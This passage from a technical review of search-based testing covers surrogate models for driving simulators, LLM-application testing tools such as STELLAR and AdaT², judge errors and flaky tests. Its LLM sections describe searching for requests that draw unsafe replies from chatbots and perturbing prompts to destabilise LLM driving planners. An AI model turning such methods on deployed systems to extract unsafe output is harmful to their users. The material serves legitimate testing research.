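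The surrogates were unusually easy to reuse because PeVi only warns the driver. The car and the pedestrian keep moving at constant speed whether or not PeVi detects anything, so all three scores depend on their movements and not on the network that recognises pedestrians. An engineer could therefore change that network and keep the surrogates. Prediction is also easier than it would be for a system that brakes or steers.

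### Surrogates for many requirements

*Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduced SAMOTA, a many-objective search method that alternates between two kinds of surrogate.

SAMOTA's global surrogates cover the whole search space. For each requirement not yet violated, SAMOTA searches these surrogates for the test most likely to violate it, then simulates the tests it finds. Because a global surrogate has to fit the whole space, it may get the details of a small area wrong. SAMOTA therefore groups promising tests into clusters, fits a local surrogate to each cluster, searches these local surrogates for better tests, and simulates the best ones. It adds all the results to a database that it uses to improve the next round of surrogates.

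Ul Haq reports that SAMOTA was significantly more effective and efficient on Pylot than earlier many-objective searches and random testing with the same time budget. The experiments took more than 300 computing hours. SAMOTA gathers its training data as it searches, so its advantage doesn't depend on a large set of earlier runs outside that budget.

SAMOTA is less suitable when a test is a long sequence of choices. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) left it out of a comparison in which each test contained up to 2,500 actions, because building an accurate surrogate for such long inputs was unrealistic.

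### Steering the search towards failing areas

A surrogate can also guide the search without replacing any simulations, as do the decision trees that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues added to NSGA-II in 2018. When Nejati and colleagues repeated that experiment on the valet parking system, the version with trees found 1,733 distinct failures and plain NSGA-II found 639. That is a ratio of 2.7, compared with 1.8 in the original study. But both studies counted two failures as distinct if any input value differed, even if the only difference was a tiny change in the pedestrian's speed.

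Because each split in a tree checks only one variable, the predicted failing regions are boxes. If the real failing region is curved, the boxes include passing tests or leave out failing ones. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024) replaced the trees with a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn a curved boundary. After several generations of NSGA-II, the program fits the classifier to all the results so far. It then draws 30 new inputs from the predicted failing region, simulates them, and starts the next round from the best tests found so far.

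They tested this on the valet parking system, with about 1,000 simulations per search and ten searches per method. To avoid counting near-copies, they divided the range of failing scores into a grid and counted only one failure per cell.

| Method | Average number of distinct failures |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93 |
| Decision trees | 69 |
| Random testing | 28 |

The classifier learns from the search's own runs, so it needs no separate training data. But it needs some failures to learn from, and this search space had only three variables and many failures. Sorokin and Kerscher warn that the classifier may help less with a system that rarely fails.

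### Predicting a whole episode

The surrogates above predict a score or verdict directly from the test input, so they have to learn the outcome of a long interaction without using its intermediate steps. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the interaction step by step. It tests agents trained by reinforcement learning over thousands of episodes (practice runs). Developers can log every step of this training, and it uses the log to build a world model, a network that predicts what happens next.

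Given a new test input, such as the shape of a track, DreamTest predicts the agent's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on. At each step, it also estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that this ending is a failure. For example, if it predicts a 70% chance of ending at step 40, with a 90% chance of failure, and a 30% chance of ending at step 41, with a 20% chance of failure, the overall score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. DreamTest averages this score over several predicted episodes because the model includes some randomness.

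The experiments covered three environments: parking a car among parked vehicles, keeping a simulated humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, in which a car drives around a track using camera images. Each method proposed 50 tests, which the researchers ran in the real simulator. They counted only failures on test inputs that had not already failed in the training log. The table gives averages over ten trials, using the best search algorithm for each kind of surrogate.

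| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DreamTest models combined | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best ten-model combination of another kind | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Single DreamTest model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best other single surrogate | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Random testing | 0.5 | 4.0 at most | 0.7 at most |

The ten combined models had a statistically significant lead over the best other combination on parking and DonkeyCar, but not on the humanoid. A single DreamTest model had a clear lead only on parking.

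The result for random testing on DonkeyCar looks too low. When the researchers ran the finished agent on tracks from the training log, it failed on 12.8% of them, so 50 similar tracks would produce about six failures. The random tracks were evidently much easier than the logged ones. The rates for the other two environments are consistent with their logs.

Predicting the steps helped most where the agent had to respond to its surroundings. When the researchers kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the test input, its ranking score on DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177, where 1 is perfect. The score barely changed on the humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205. The humanoid's test input is its starting posture, which largely determines whether it will fall.

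No search algorithm was best everywhere. Ranking scores a pool of 3,000 candidates and keeps the best, while the other two algorithms start from failures in the training log and modify them. The combined DreamTest models found the following numbers of new failures:

| Search algorithm | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
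| Hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm's 50 tests produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated failures from the log. The same algorithm found 6.7 new failures when it used a less accurate surrogate. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accuracy kept the search close to known failures, while noisier scores let it move away.

### What DreamTest costs

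The training logs contained 5,099 episodes for parking, 12,000 for the humanoid and 5,779 for DonkeyCar. If the developers kept these logs, they don't need to run extra simulations. Otherwise, they would have to generate them, which for DonkeyCar would take about two days at 30 seconds per episode. The logs also contain mistakes because they record how the agent behaved while it was still learning. When the researchers reran the DonkeyCar tests with the finished agent, 10% of the verdicts changed.

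Training one DreamTest model took about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, while an ordinary neural-network surrogate took less than 10 minutes. Training ten DonkeyCar models one after another therefore takes about ten hours, and ranking and running 50 tests then takes 25 to 30 minutes. In those ten hours, a tester could run about 1,000 random tests and, at the rate in the experiment, find up to 14 failures. DreamTest's first 50 tests found 12.2, so with training time included, it roughly matches random testing on the first batch. It does better on later batches as long as it keeps finding new failures.

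Hill climbing on DonkeyCar took 30 to 40 hours per search, mostly because the program had trouble building valid tracks from its starting points. The surrogate had little to do with this delay, since the same problem occurred with the ordinary neural network. A count of simulator runs would not include the time spent building tracks.

### Choosing between two simulators

A tester can run a simpler simulation instead of training a model to predict the result of a detailed one. A detailed driving simulator generates sensor data and models the physics of the car. A simple simulator may give the driving software the exact positions of other road users and move the car according to a few equations. The simple simulator is faster, but it can give a different verdict on the same test.

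In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree. They ran 592 scenarios in both and recorded whether the verdicts matched. During an NSGA-II search, SimFusion uses the simple simulator only if the classifier gives a probability of agreement above 80%, and otherwise uses the detailed one.

The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and on 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, with both simulators reporting a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Most disagreements occurred because the simple simulator missed a failure.

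The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate search based on Aliashrafi Jodat's rule. Each entry below gives the average number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator, with the number of tests tried in brackets.

| Scenario and time limit | Simple only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware: pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 (663) | 76 (360) | 164 (310) | 247 (410) |
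| Autoware: cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 (613) | 129 (320) | 88 (825) | 177 (305) |
| FrenetiX: lane change, 6 hours | 6 (273) | 16 (70) | 37 (267) | 44 (118) |

SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario and used the detailed simulator 31% less often than the search that used no other simulator. The time limits exclude the extra runs needed to confirm failures first found in the simple simulator.

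Prediction errors can cancel out the time a surrogate saves. In the cut-in scenario, the search with the surrogate tried more than twice as many tests as the search with the detailed simulator alone but found fewer failures. This may be because the search used the surrogate's average error as its margin. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 42% of them would exceed that margin.

Speed can't explain all of SimFusion's advantage either. In the cut-in scenario, it found 38% more failures than the detailed simulator alone, with slightly fewer tests. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that each simulator leads the search to different areas, so using both can find more. They credit the gains to the classifier, but their comparison with random switching suggests that it contributed only part of them. On FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than random switching, which implies that random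 switching found about 36, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

Collecting the training data for Autoware took 7.4 hours. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion needed 44 seconds of search per failure, or 62 seconds when the collection time is divided among six searches. The surrogate needed 99 seconds, including its training. With only one search, SimFusion's figure would rise to about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone, so SimFusion would start to save time with the second search. Its advantage is smaller in the cut-in scenario, at 51 seconds compared with 70, excluding training. If the training data for that scenario took equally long to collect, SimFusion would need about eight searches to make up the time.

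SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and on FrenetiX 16% failed. An average pedestrian search ran about 168 tests in the simple simulator, so it may have missed around 30 failures while finding 247.

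## Testing language-model applications by search

A chatbot usually answers within seconds, so slow runs are less of a problem than they are with a driving simulator. It is harder to make small changes to the input. A search has to change a test input slightly and check whether the score improves. This is simple with a number but difficult with a sentence, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing.

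Scoring is also harder. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a single run can mislead the search. A written reply also has no physical measurement to use as a score, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Testers often have a second language model, called the judge, score the reply, but the judge can make mistakes too.

### Describing a request by its features

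One solution is to search over descriptions of requests and have a language model write the requests. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each request by its content (such as the type of place a driver wants), its style (such as politeness or slang) and its perturbations (such as missing words, or words that sound like the intended ones). The search changes only these features, and a model called the generator turns each combination into a sentence.

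In an invented example, a driver asks an in-car assistant for a restaurant. The three features are the cuisine, the minimum rating and the wording. The fitness function scores the place the assistant returns, with a weight of 2 for the type of place and 1 each for the cuisine and rating. A rating half a point below the minimum scores 0.75 instead of 1. Dividing the weighted total by 4 gives a score from 0 to 1, which the search tries to lower.

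| | Before mutation | After mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | Thai | Thai |
| Minimum rating | 4 | 4 |
| Wording | Plain | Indirect |
| Request | Find me a Thai restaurant rated at least 4 | I fancy a green curry, somewhere rated 4 or better |
| Place returned | Thai restaurant, rated 3.5 | Indian restaurant, rated 3.5 |
| Fitness | (2 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.94 | (2 + 0 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69 |

The mutation changed one feature and nearly every word. The score fell, so the search keeps the indirect wording and might next try it with another cuisine.

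The double weight and the rule that a score below 0.75 is a failure both come from STELLAR. Under that rule, the first test passes even though the restaurant's rating is lower than the driver asked for. A restaurant with the wrong cuisine and an acceptable rating would also pass, with a score of exactly 0.75. An engineer who counts any unmet condition as a failure would need a stricter oracle.

### How STELLAR searches

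STELLAR uses NSGA-II, with a population of 20 requests:

1. Draw 20 random combinations of features and remove clashes, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
2. Insert each combination into a prompt, along with some example requests, and have the generator write the new request.
3. Send the requests to the application and score its replies.
4. Choose parents by their scores, then swap and mutate their features to create new combinations.
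5. Remove any request whose text is too similar to another's, and repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.
6. Apply the oracle to every test the search has run.

The program converts ratings to evenly spaced numbers so that a mutation can change them in small steps. For unordered features such as cuisine, it picks another value. In step 5, it compares the finished sentences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

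Sorokin and colleagues tested two kinds of application. SafeQA sends a language model requests for help with harmful acts and checks whether the reply is unsafe. Its eight features can be combined in 5,600 ways. The judge gives each reply a safety score from 0 to 1 during the search and a yes-or-no verdict after it.

NaviQA covers two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one built on public Yelp data and the other an industrial system from BMW. It has 13 features and over 11 million combinations. One objective compares the returned places with the request, as in the example above. The other is the judge's score for the reply, weighted 0.55 for relevance, 0.3 for brevity and 0.15 for a useful follow-up. A score below 0.75 on either objective counts as a failure. A reply that gets zero for brevity can score at most 0.70, so it fails even if it is relevant and has a good follow-up.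 The failure counts therefore include wordy answers as well as wrong restaurants.

### What STELLAR found

The baselines were random testing, a covering array of strength four and, for SafeQA, an earlier tool called ASTRAL that tries to cover combinations of features without using test results. Each search ran for two hours on SafeQA or three hours on NaviQA, and the researchers repeated it six times. The whole study took more than 234,000 tests and 24 days, or about nine seconds per test.

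On SafeQA, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for the small model Mistral 7B. On average, this was 2.2 times the failure rate of the best baseline. On NaviQA, the share ranged from 24% to 39%, on average 2.5 times the best baseline's rate. The differences were statistically significant.

For the BMW assistant, the researchers sorted the failures from all methods into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems. The expert found all nine types realistic and had never seen two of them in earlier tests. In one, a distorted request led the assistant to misread a place name. In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions about search filters. STELLAR found 83% of the failures of the first type and 60% of the second, but it also found more failures overall, so it would be expected to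 have a large share of most types. Its largest share, 91%, was of failed calls to the assistant's server, which may be unrelated to how the model handles language.

The failures STELLAR found were not always more varied than those found by random testing. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. On four of the six models in SafeQA, random testing reached more clusters than STELLAR, despite finding far fewer failures. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were hardest to find, STELLAR reached 98% of the clusters and random testing reached 96%.

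### Trading failures for variety

A follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026), makes variety one of the objectives. The program keeps an archive of past failures and rewards a new test for being far from all of them, measured by embeddings. It also regularly replaces the worst tests in the population with new ones. One version draws the replacements at random, while the other draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

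The study added CarQA, in which an assistant controls windows, lights, heating and similar functions. CarQA also has an open version (I) and a BMW version (II). With CarQA and newer models, the study covered 18 combinations of application and model. The table averages each application's results across models, and "diversified" means the version that keeps the farthest candidate. To measure spread, the researchers sampled the same number of failures from each method and calculated the share of clusters each sample covered.

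| Application | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: diversified | Failures: random | Spread: STELLAR | Spread: diversified | Spread: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| NaviQA-I | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| NaviQA-II | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| CarQA-I | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

Diversified search found between a quarter and nearly half fewer failures than STELLAR, but they were more spread out. Its average spread over all five applications was 78%, the same as for random testing. Its advantage over random testing is that it finds more failures, usually with a similar spread. On CarQA-II, however, it found only slightly more, averaging 147 failures compared with 144 for random testing.

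Comparing equal-sized samples of failures is fair per failure, but it leaves out the benefit of finding more. STELLAR's full set of 207 failures on SafeQA may include more kinds than a sample shows. A high failure count can also be misleading. On CarQA-I, the covering array found 57 failures, more than diversified search, but its sampled failures covered only 28% of the clusters.

Sorokin and colleagues report no significant difference in failure counts between STELLAR and its diversified versions on SafeQA. This is surprising because, over six runs on one model, STELLAR averaged 412 failures (standard deviation 50) and the version with random replacements averaged 230 (standard deviation 11).

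### When the judge is wrong

Both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, after comparing several models for accuracy, speed and cost. For SafeQA, the researchers checked the judge against 1,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection with safety labels. For NaviQA, ten people from BMW rated 30 answers, and the researchers compared the judge's ratings with the majority's. For CarQA, people labelled a few dozen answers. The judge's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with false alarms and missed failures, was 0.79 for SafeQA, 0.71 for NaviQA and 0.96 for CarQA.

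People also sometimes disagreed with each other. For NaviQA, their agreement was substantial on relevance and follow-up but only moderate on brevity, so part of the judge's error on brevity arises because the criterion is vague.

A judge's accuracy on a balanced sample is a poor guide to what share of its reported failures are real, because that share falls as the application improves and bad replies become rarer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If 500 of 1,000 replies are bad, it reports 400 real failures and 50 false ones. If only 100 are bad, it reports 80 real failures and 90 false ones.

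A guided search can make this worse. If the judge tends to mark down any reply that mentions a price, requests about prices get low scores, and the search produces more of them. Random testing triggers the same error only as often as such requests come up. Judge errors could therefore account for some of STELLAR's lead over random testing. The separate verdict on SafeQA gives limited protection, because it comes from the same model with a different prompt. The experts who reviewed samples of the BMW failures considered the types realistic, but neither study gives a false-alarm rate for the failures that the search found, which a tester would need.

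*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline, a bank, a shop and a telecoms company against rules such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". Its program extracts these rules from the agent's own replies. For each rule, a multi-armed bandit chooses one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail. The reward is 1 for a passing test, 0.5 for an inconclusive one and 0 for a failing one, because a failure may come from the agent, a badly written test or the judge.

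This choice could steer the program away from real faults. It assumes that the agent usually follows its rules, which was true here. Of about 970 valid tests, only 15 received a failing verdict when the researchers reran them, and a human expert confirmed a fault in 12 of those. Ten of the 12 came from the changed tests. For AgentEval, an earlier method the team rebuilt for comparison, the expert confirmed 6 of 18. The expert was one of the authors and knew which method had produced each test.

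The judge wrongly failed at most 0.5% of the replies that followed the rules. The judge was GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, and each test specified exactly what would count as a failure, which is easier to check than whether a reply is too wordy. In exchange, 9% to 22% of the runs were inconclusive, mostly because the judge gave no verdict.

### Varying replies and odd requests

Both STELLAR studies repeated the whole search six times, which shows whether the number of failures is stable but not whether a particular request would fail again. If every request had a 5% chance of a bad reply, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 failing requests, even though no request was more likely to fail than any other. Neither study reports rerunning individual failing requests. Lin and colleagues ran each finished test a second time and took their confirmed faults from the second run.

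A test can also fail because the generated request is invalid. Two experts reviewed 50 generated NaviQA requests and judged 93.5% valid, and the figure for CarQA was 96%. These checks came before the search, which may favour invalid requests if the application handles them badly.

Some of the published CarQA failures are open to this objection. In one, the user asked the assistant to "turn the headlights", without saying "on" or "off", and it failed because it left them off. In another, the user asked it to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and it failed because it asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C, though most people would ask the same question. In a third, the assistant closes the windows and claims to have switched off the headlights without being asked, but elsewhere the study pairs the same reply with a longer request in which the user complains that the windows are open and the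 headlights are blaring.

Odd wording can still expose a real fault. Drivers do say things like "kill the fan", and the assistant refused that request, apparently because it took the verb for a threat. Missing or misheard words are also realistic when the text comes from speech recognition, but the tester then has to decide how a sensible assistant would respond, which is often by asking the driver to clarify.

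### Changing what a driving model sees

A tester can do without a judge when the application returns an action instead of prose. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that drive a simulated car on a motorway. The prompt describes the traffic, and the model chooses one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

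They froze the simulation at one moment and used adaptive stress testing with Monte Carlo tree search to choose changes to the prompt. The search can set a cautious or aggressive driving style, remove the positions, speeds, accelerations, lanes or worked examples, add sensor noise, or shuffle the details. Each level of the tree adds one change. There are 240 possible settings that keep at least one kind of sensor data.

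At each new setting, the program asks the model for five answers and stores them, then reuses them if the search returns to that setting. One of the scores measures how much the five answers disagree. It is calculated by subtracting each action's share of the answers from 1, multiplying the results together, and scaling the product so that five different answers score 1. Five identical answers score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.49, and four different actions, one of them appearing twice, score 0.94. In one scene, a small Llama model chose to slow down all five times when the prompt was cautious, had no examples and listed the details in shuffled order. Removing the lane information raised the score from 0 to 0.94.

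The reward is the change in this score from one setting to the next. Unlike the reward in the earlier aircraft tests, it doesn't include probability, so the search isn't penalized for unlikely settings such as losing three sensors at once. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily indicate danger, since five different actions might all be safe and five identical ones might all end in a crash. When a setting adds noise or shuffles the details, the five prompts also differ, so the disagreement may come from the prompts rather than from inconsistency in the model.

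For this reason Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a score based on the simulator's reward, which favours speed and penalises collisions. In ten test drives with the model Qwen, prompts chosen by this score affected the driving and sometimes led to crashes, though the researchers found it hard to cause them consistently. Prompts chosen for disagreement had no clear effect on how well the car drove.

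The evidence that the tree helps is weak. The researchers searched 20 scenes for each of three models, once covering nearly all the settings and twice covering about a quarter. For searches that used entropy, another measure of disagreement, the table shows the share of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions.

| Model | Nearly all settings | A quarter, up to seven changes | A quarter, up to five changes |
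|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can replace a full one, but their study does not compare the searches with random choice. A random quarter of the settings would also be expected to have the same share of inconsistent answers as the full set. A search that had learned where the model's answers are inconsistent should have found a higher share, and these searches mostly did not.

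Each scene has only 240 settings, so a tester could also skip the search and try them all. Getting five answers for every setting in 20 scenes would take 24,000 answers, which the researchers estimated would cost $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

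## Whether a failure found by search is real

Some failures that a search reports don't deserve an engineer's attention, such as crashes that no driver could have avoided or chatbot replies that a judge wrongly marked down. Even with a fair requirement and an accurate oracle, a reported failure can be false in four ways:

- The test input is one that the system would never meet, or one that has no correct answer.
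- The simulator gives a different result when the tester repeats the test.
- The system passes the same test in another simulator.
- The physical system behaves differently from the simulated one.

False failures send engineers looking for faults that don't exist. They also distort comparisons between search methods, because researchers usually rank methods by the number of failures they find.

### Why guided search attracts false failures

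A search is guided by a score, which can fall because the simulator went wrong as well as because the system did. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) reports an example from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Because of a bug, the car drove straight through a street barrier in every run, but the number of collisions CARLA reported varied from zero to five. Unlike random testing, a search that rewards collisions would treat the run with five as its best test so far and generate more tests like it, just as it would generate more tests like those a judge had scored wrongly as failures.

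Guided search also runs many tests near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small random error can change the verdict. Suppose a simulator's error in the closest distance between two cars follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A test with a true distance of 10 m will practically never register as a collision, but one with a true distance of 1 m will do so in about 2% of runs. A search that runs 100 tests like the second will produce about two false collisions on average, and will then explore around them.

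### Images that no longer show the right answer

A program that classifies animals will name an animal even if the picture shows a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore call a test input valid only if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the permitted labels. A valid image can still look unrealistic.

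A failure can be false even when the input is valid. Test generators usually start from an image with a known label, change it, and assume that the label still applies. If the changes turn a 5 into a 1, a network that classifies it as a 1 is correct, but the generator counts a failure.

Riccio and Tonella collected images from five generators, all misclassified by the networks under test. They asked 220 people to label the images, with two people per image, and excluded any image whose validity the two disagreed about. The table shows the share of images that people recognised as digits, and the share of those that still showed the original digit.

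| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten: valid | Handwritten: same digit | House numbers: valid | House numbers: same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Features inside a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Features inside a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
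| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's images of house numbers looked convincing, but only about 8% of its reported failures were real mistakes by the network. DLFuzz did well on handwritten digits because it adds only slight noise. Such noise rarely occurs unless someone attacks the system, so these failures matter more for security than for everyday use.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran a genetic search over the internal features of three kinds of image generator. The fitness function was the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class. Across all experiments, the search produced 1,819 misclassified images, and human assessors confirmed 634 of them (35%) as valid images of the original class. The true share may be somewhat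 higher, because images the assessors disagreed on count as unconfirmed.

They also ran each search with small and large initial changes. With a diffusion model and images of house numbers, the larger changes raised the number of misclassified images from 66 to 95 but cut the number of confirmed failures from 15 to 4. With small colour photographs, misclassified images rose from 78 to 87 and confirmed failures from 29 to 37. Counting only misclassified images would make the larger changes look better in both cases.

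Having two people check every image is slow, so some testers use automatic validity filters. A typical filter is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the filter rejects the image as unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Both rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's house numbers that people could read, apparently because the images were black and white. Both also accepted four images from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. These filters take little compute once trained, but they don't check whether the label still applies, which was the bigger problem with the house numbers.

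### Tests that pass in one run and fail in the next

A flaky test passes in some runs and fails in others even though neither the test nor the software has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for the slowest, Transfuser, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random seeds and used the simulators' most repeatable settings wherever they could. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

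| Simulator and driving software | Time per run | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 min | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 min | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 12 min | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 2 min | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1 min | 1% | – | – | – |

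The last two rows use the same simulator and driving software, so much of the difference comes from the traffic and the more complex roads. Pylot and Transfuser both contain neural networks, but Pylot passes its networks' output to a conventional controller, which may smooth out small differences between camera images.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer version of Transfuser, and the number of violations varied between runs in 40 of them. None of 200 scenarios varied in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, but those tests also used different driving software and had no pedestrians. The researchers suggest several causes of the variation, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors, code that depends on the computer's real clock, and game engines designed for graphics rather than repeatability. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical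 Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics, rendering and parallel tasks as sources. Such flakiness is a particular problem for adaptive stress testing, which returns to an earlier point in a run by replaying its random seeds.

Testers have often discarded flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. To see what is lost by discarding flaky tests, Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them from CARLA. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hits another vehicle in some runs and narrowly misses it in others.

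They argue for discarding only the impossible case. Their argument is convincing for the 28, because real traffic never repeats exactly, and a car that sometimes hits another vehicle in nearly identical conditions has a problem. The argument is less clear for the unstable vehicles, since the fault may lie in the connection between the simulator and the driving software. The videos also did not cover BeamNG, where flakiness was most common.

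Discarding flaky tests could remove nearly every failure. When each of 1,000 tests was run ten times, Pylot came too close to another vehicle at least once in 66 of them. Running each test once revealed 19 such failures. The table's figure for Pylot corresponds to 64 flaky tests, so almost none of the 66 can have failed every time.

### A test that fails three times in five

Suppose a search finds a crash, and the tester reruns the test five times and gets three more crashes. The original run should not count, because the search selected it for having crashed.

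The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to know. The test may be harmless, with the simulator occasionally producing a false crash. The table gives the chance that a harmless test would crash this often, for two assumed rates of false crashes.

| False crashes in harmless tests | 3 or more in 5 | 6 or more in 10 | 12 or more in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 0.12% | 0.0003% | Practically zero |
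| 20% of runs | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

If a harmless test crashes in 5% of runs, five repeats are enough to check a single suspicious test. But if the search returns 1,000 harmless candidates, about one of them will crash at least three times in five, so the tester should continue to ten repeats. At a 20% crash rate, checking 1,000 candidates takes about 20 repeats each. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring a simulator's flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

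Showing that the system crashes more often than not takes far more runs. A test that crashes half the time has a 50% chance of producing three or more crashes in five runs. If the 60% crash rate continued, the tester would need about 80 runs, with 48 crashes, to rule out a true rate of half or less at the usual 5% significance level. With Pylot, that would take seven and a half hours for one test.

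A rule that accepts a failure only if the test crashes in all five runs is strict. A test that crashes in 60% of runs would meet it 8% of the time, and one that crashes in 90% of runs would meet it 59% of the time. Repeating a test also can't expose a simulator fault that occurs every time, such as the one that let the car drive through the barrier.

### Predicting which tests need repeats

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. A classifier uses the test input and the scores from that run to predict whether any score would vary noticeably over ten runs. Its F1 score was between 0.82 and 0.96 in three set-ups. Running each test twice and comparing the scores gave F1 scores of only 0.54 to 0.83, because two runs revealed just 37% to 71% of the flaky tests. Five runs revealed 75% to 93%.

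They then used classifiers to decide when to stop repeating each test. With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 10,000 for running every test ten times and 7,391 for a simple rule that stops when the scores so far agree. With BeamNG, the classifiers needed slightly more simulations than the simple rule. The lowest scores found with the classifiers were slightly higher than those from ten runs per test.

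The training data came from running 1,000 tests ten times each, which for Pylot takes 39 days on one machine. The classifiers saved 3,760 simulations compared with the simple rule, so they would have to be used in about three experiments of this size to save as many simulations as their training data required.

Aliashrafi Jodat learns readable rules that predict a test's verdict from its inputs and reports that flaky results in the training data change the rules very little. An engineer can compare such rules with the system's documentation, which is harder with a classifier that only outputs a probability.

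### Failures that several simulators share

If a failure comes from a fault in one simulator, the system may pass the same test in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a search method that runs every test in two simulators during the search. It has four objectives: the score in each simulator, the difference between the two scores, and the distance from earlier tests. The search therefore favours varied tests that fail or nearly fail in both simulators.

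The study tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Each test input was a road made of five segments, and a run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the lane's centre. After each search, the study reran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then swaps the tests, and 47% for searches in one simulator. The comparison with single-simulator searches favours MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from the single-simulator searches had to recur in two.

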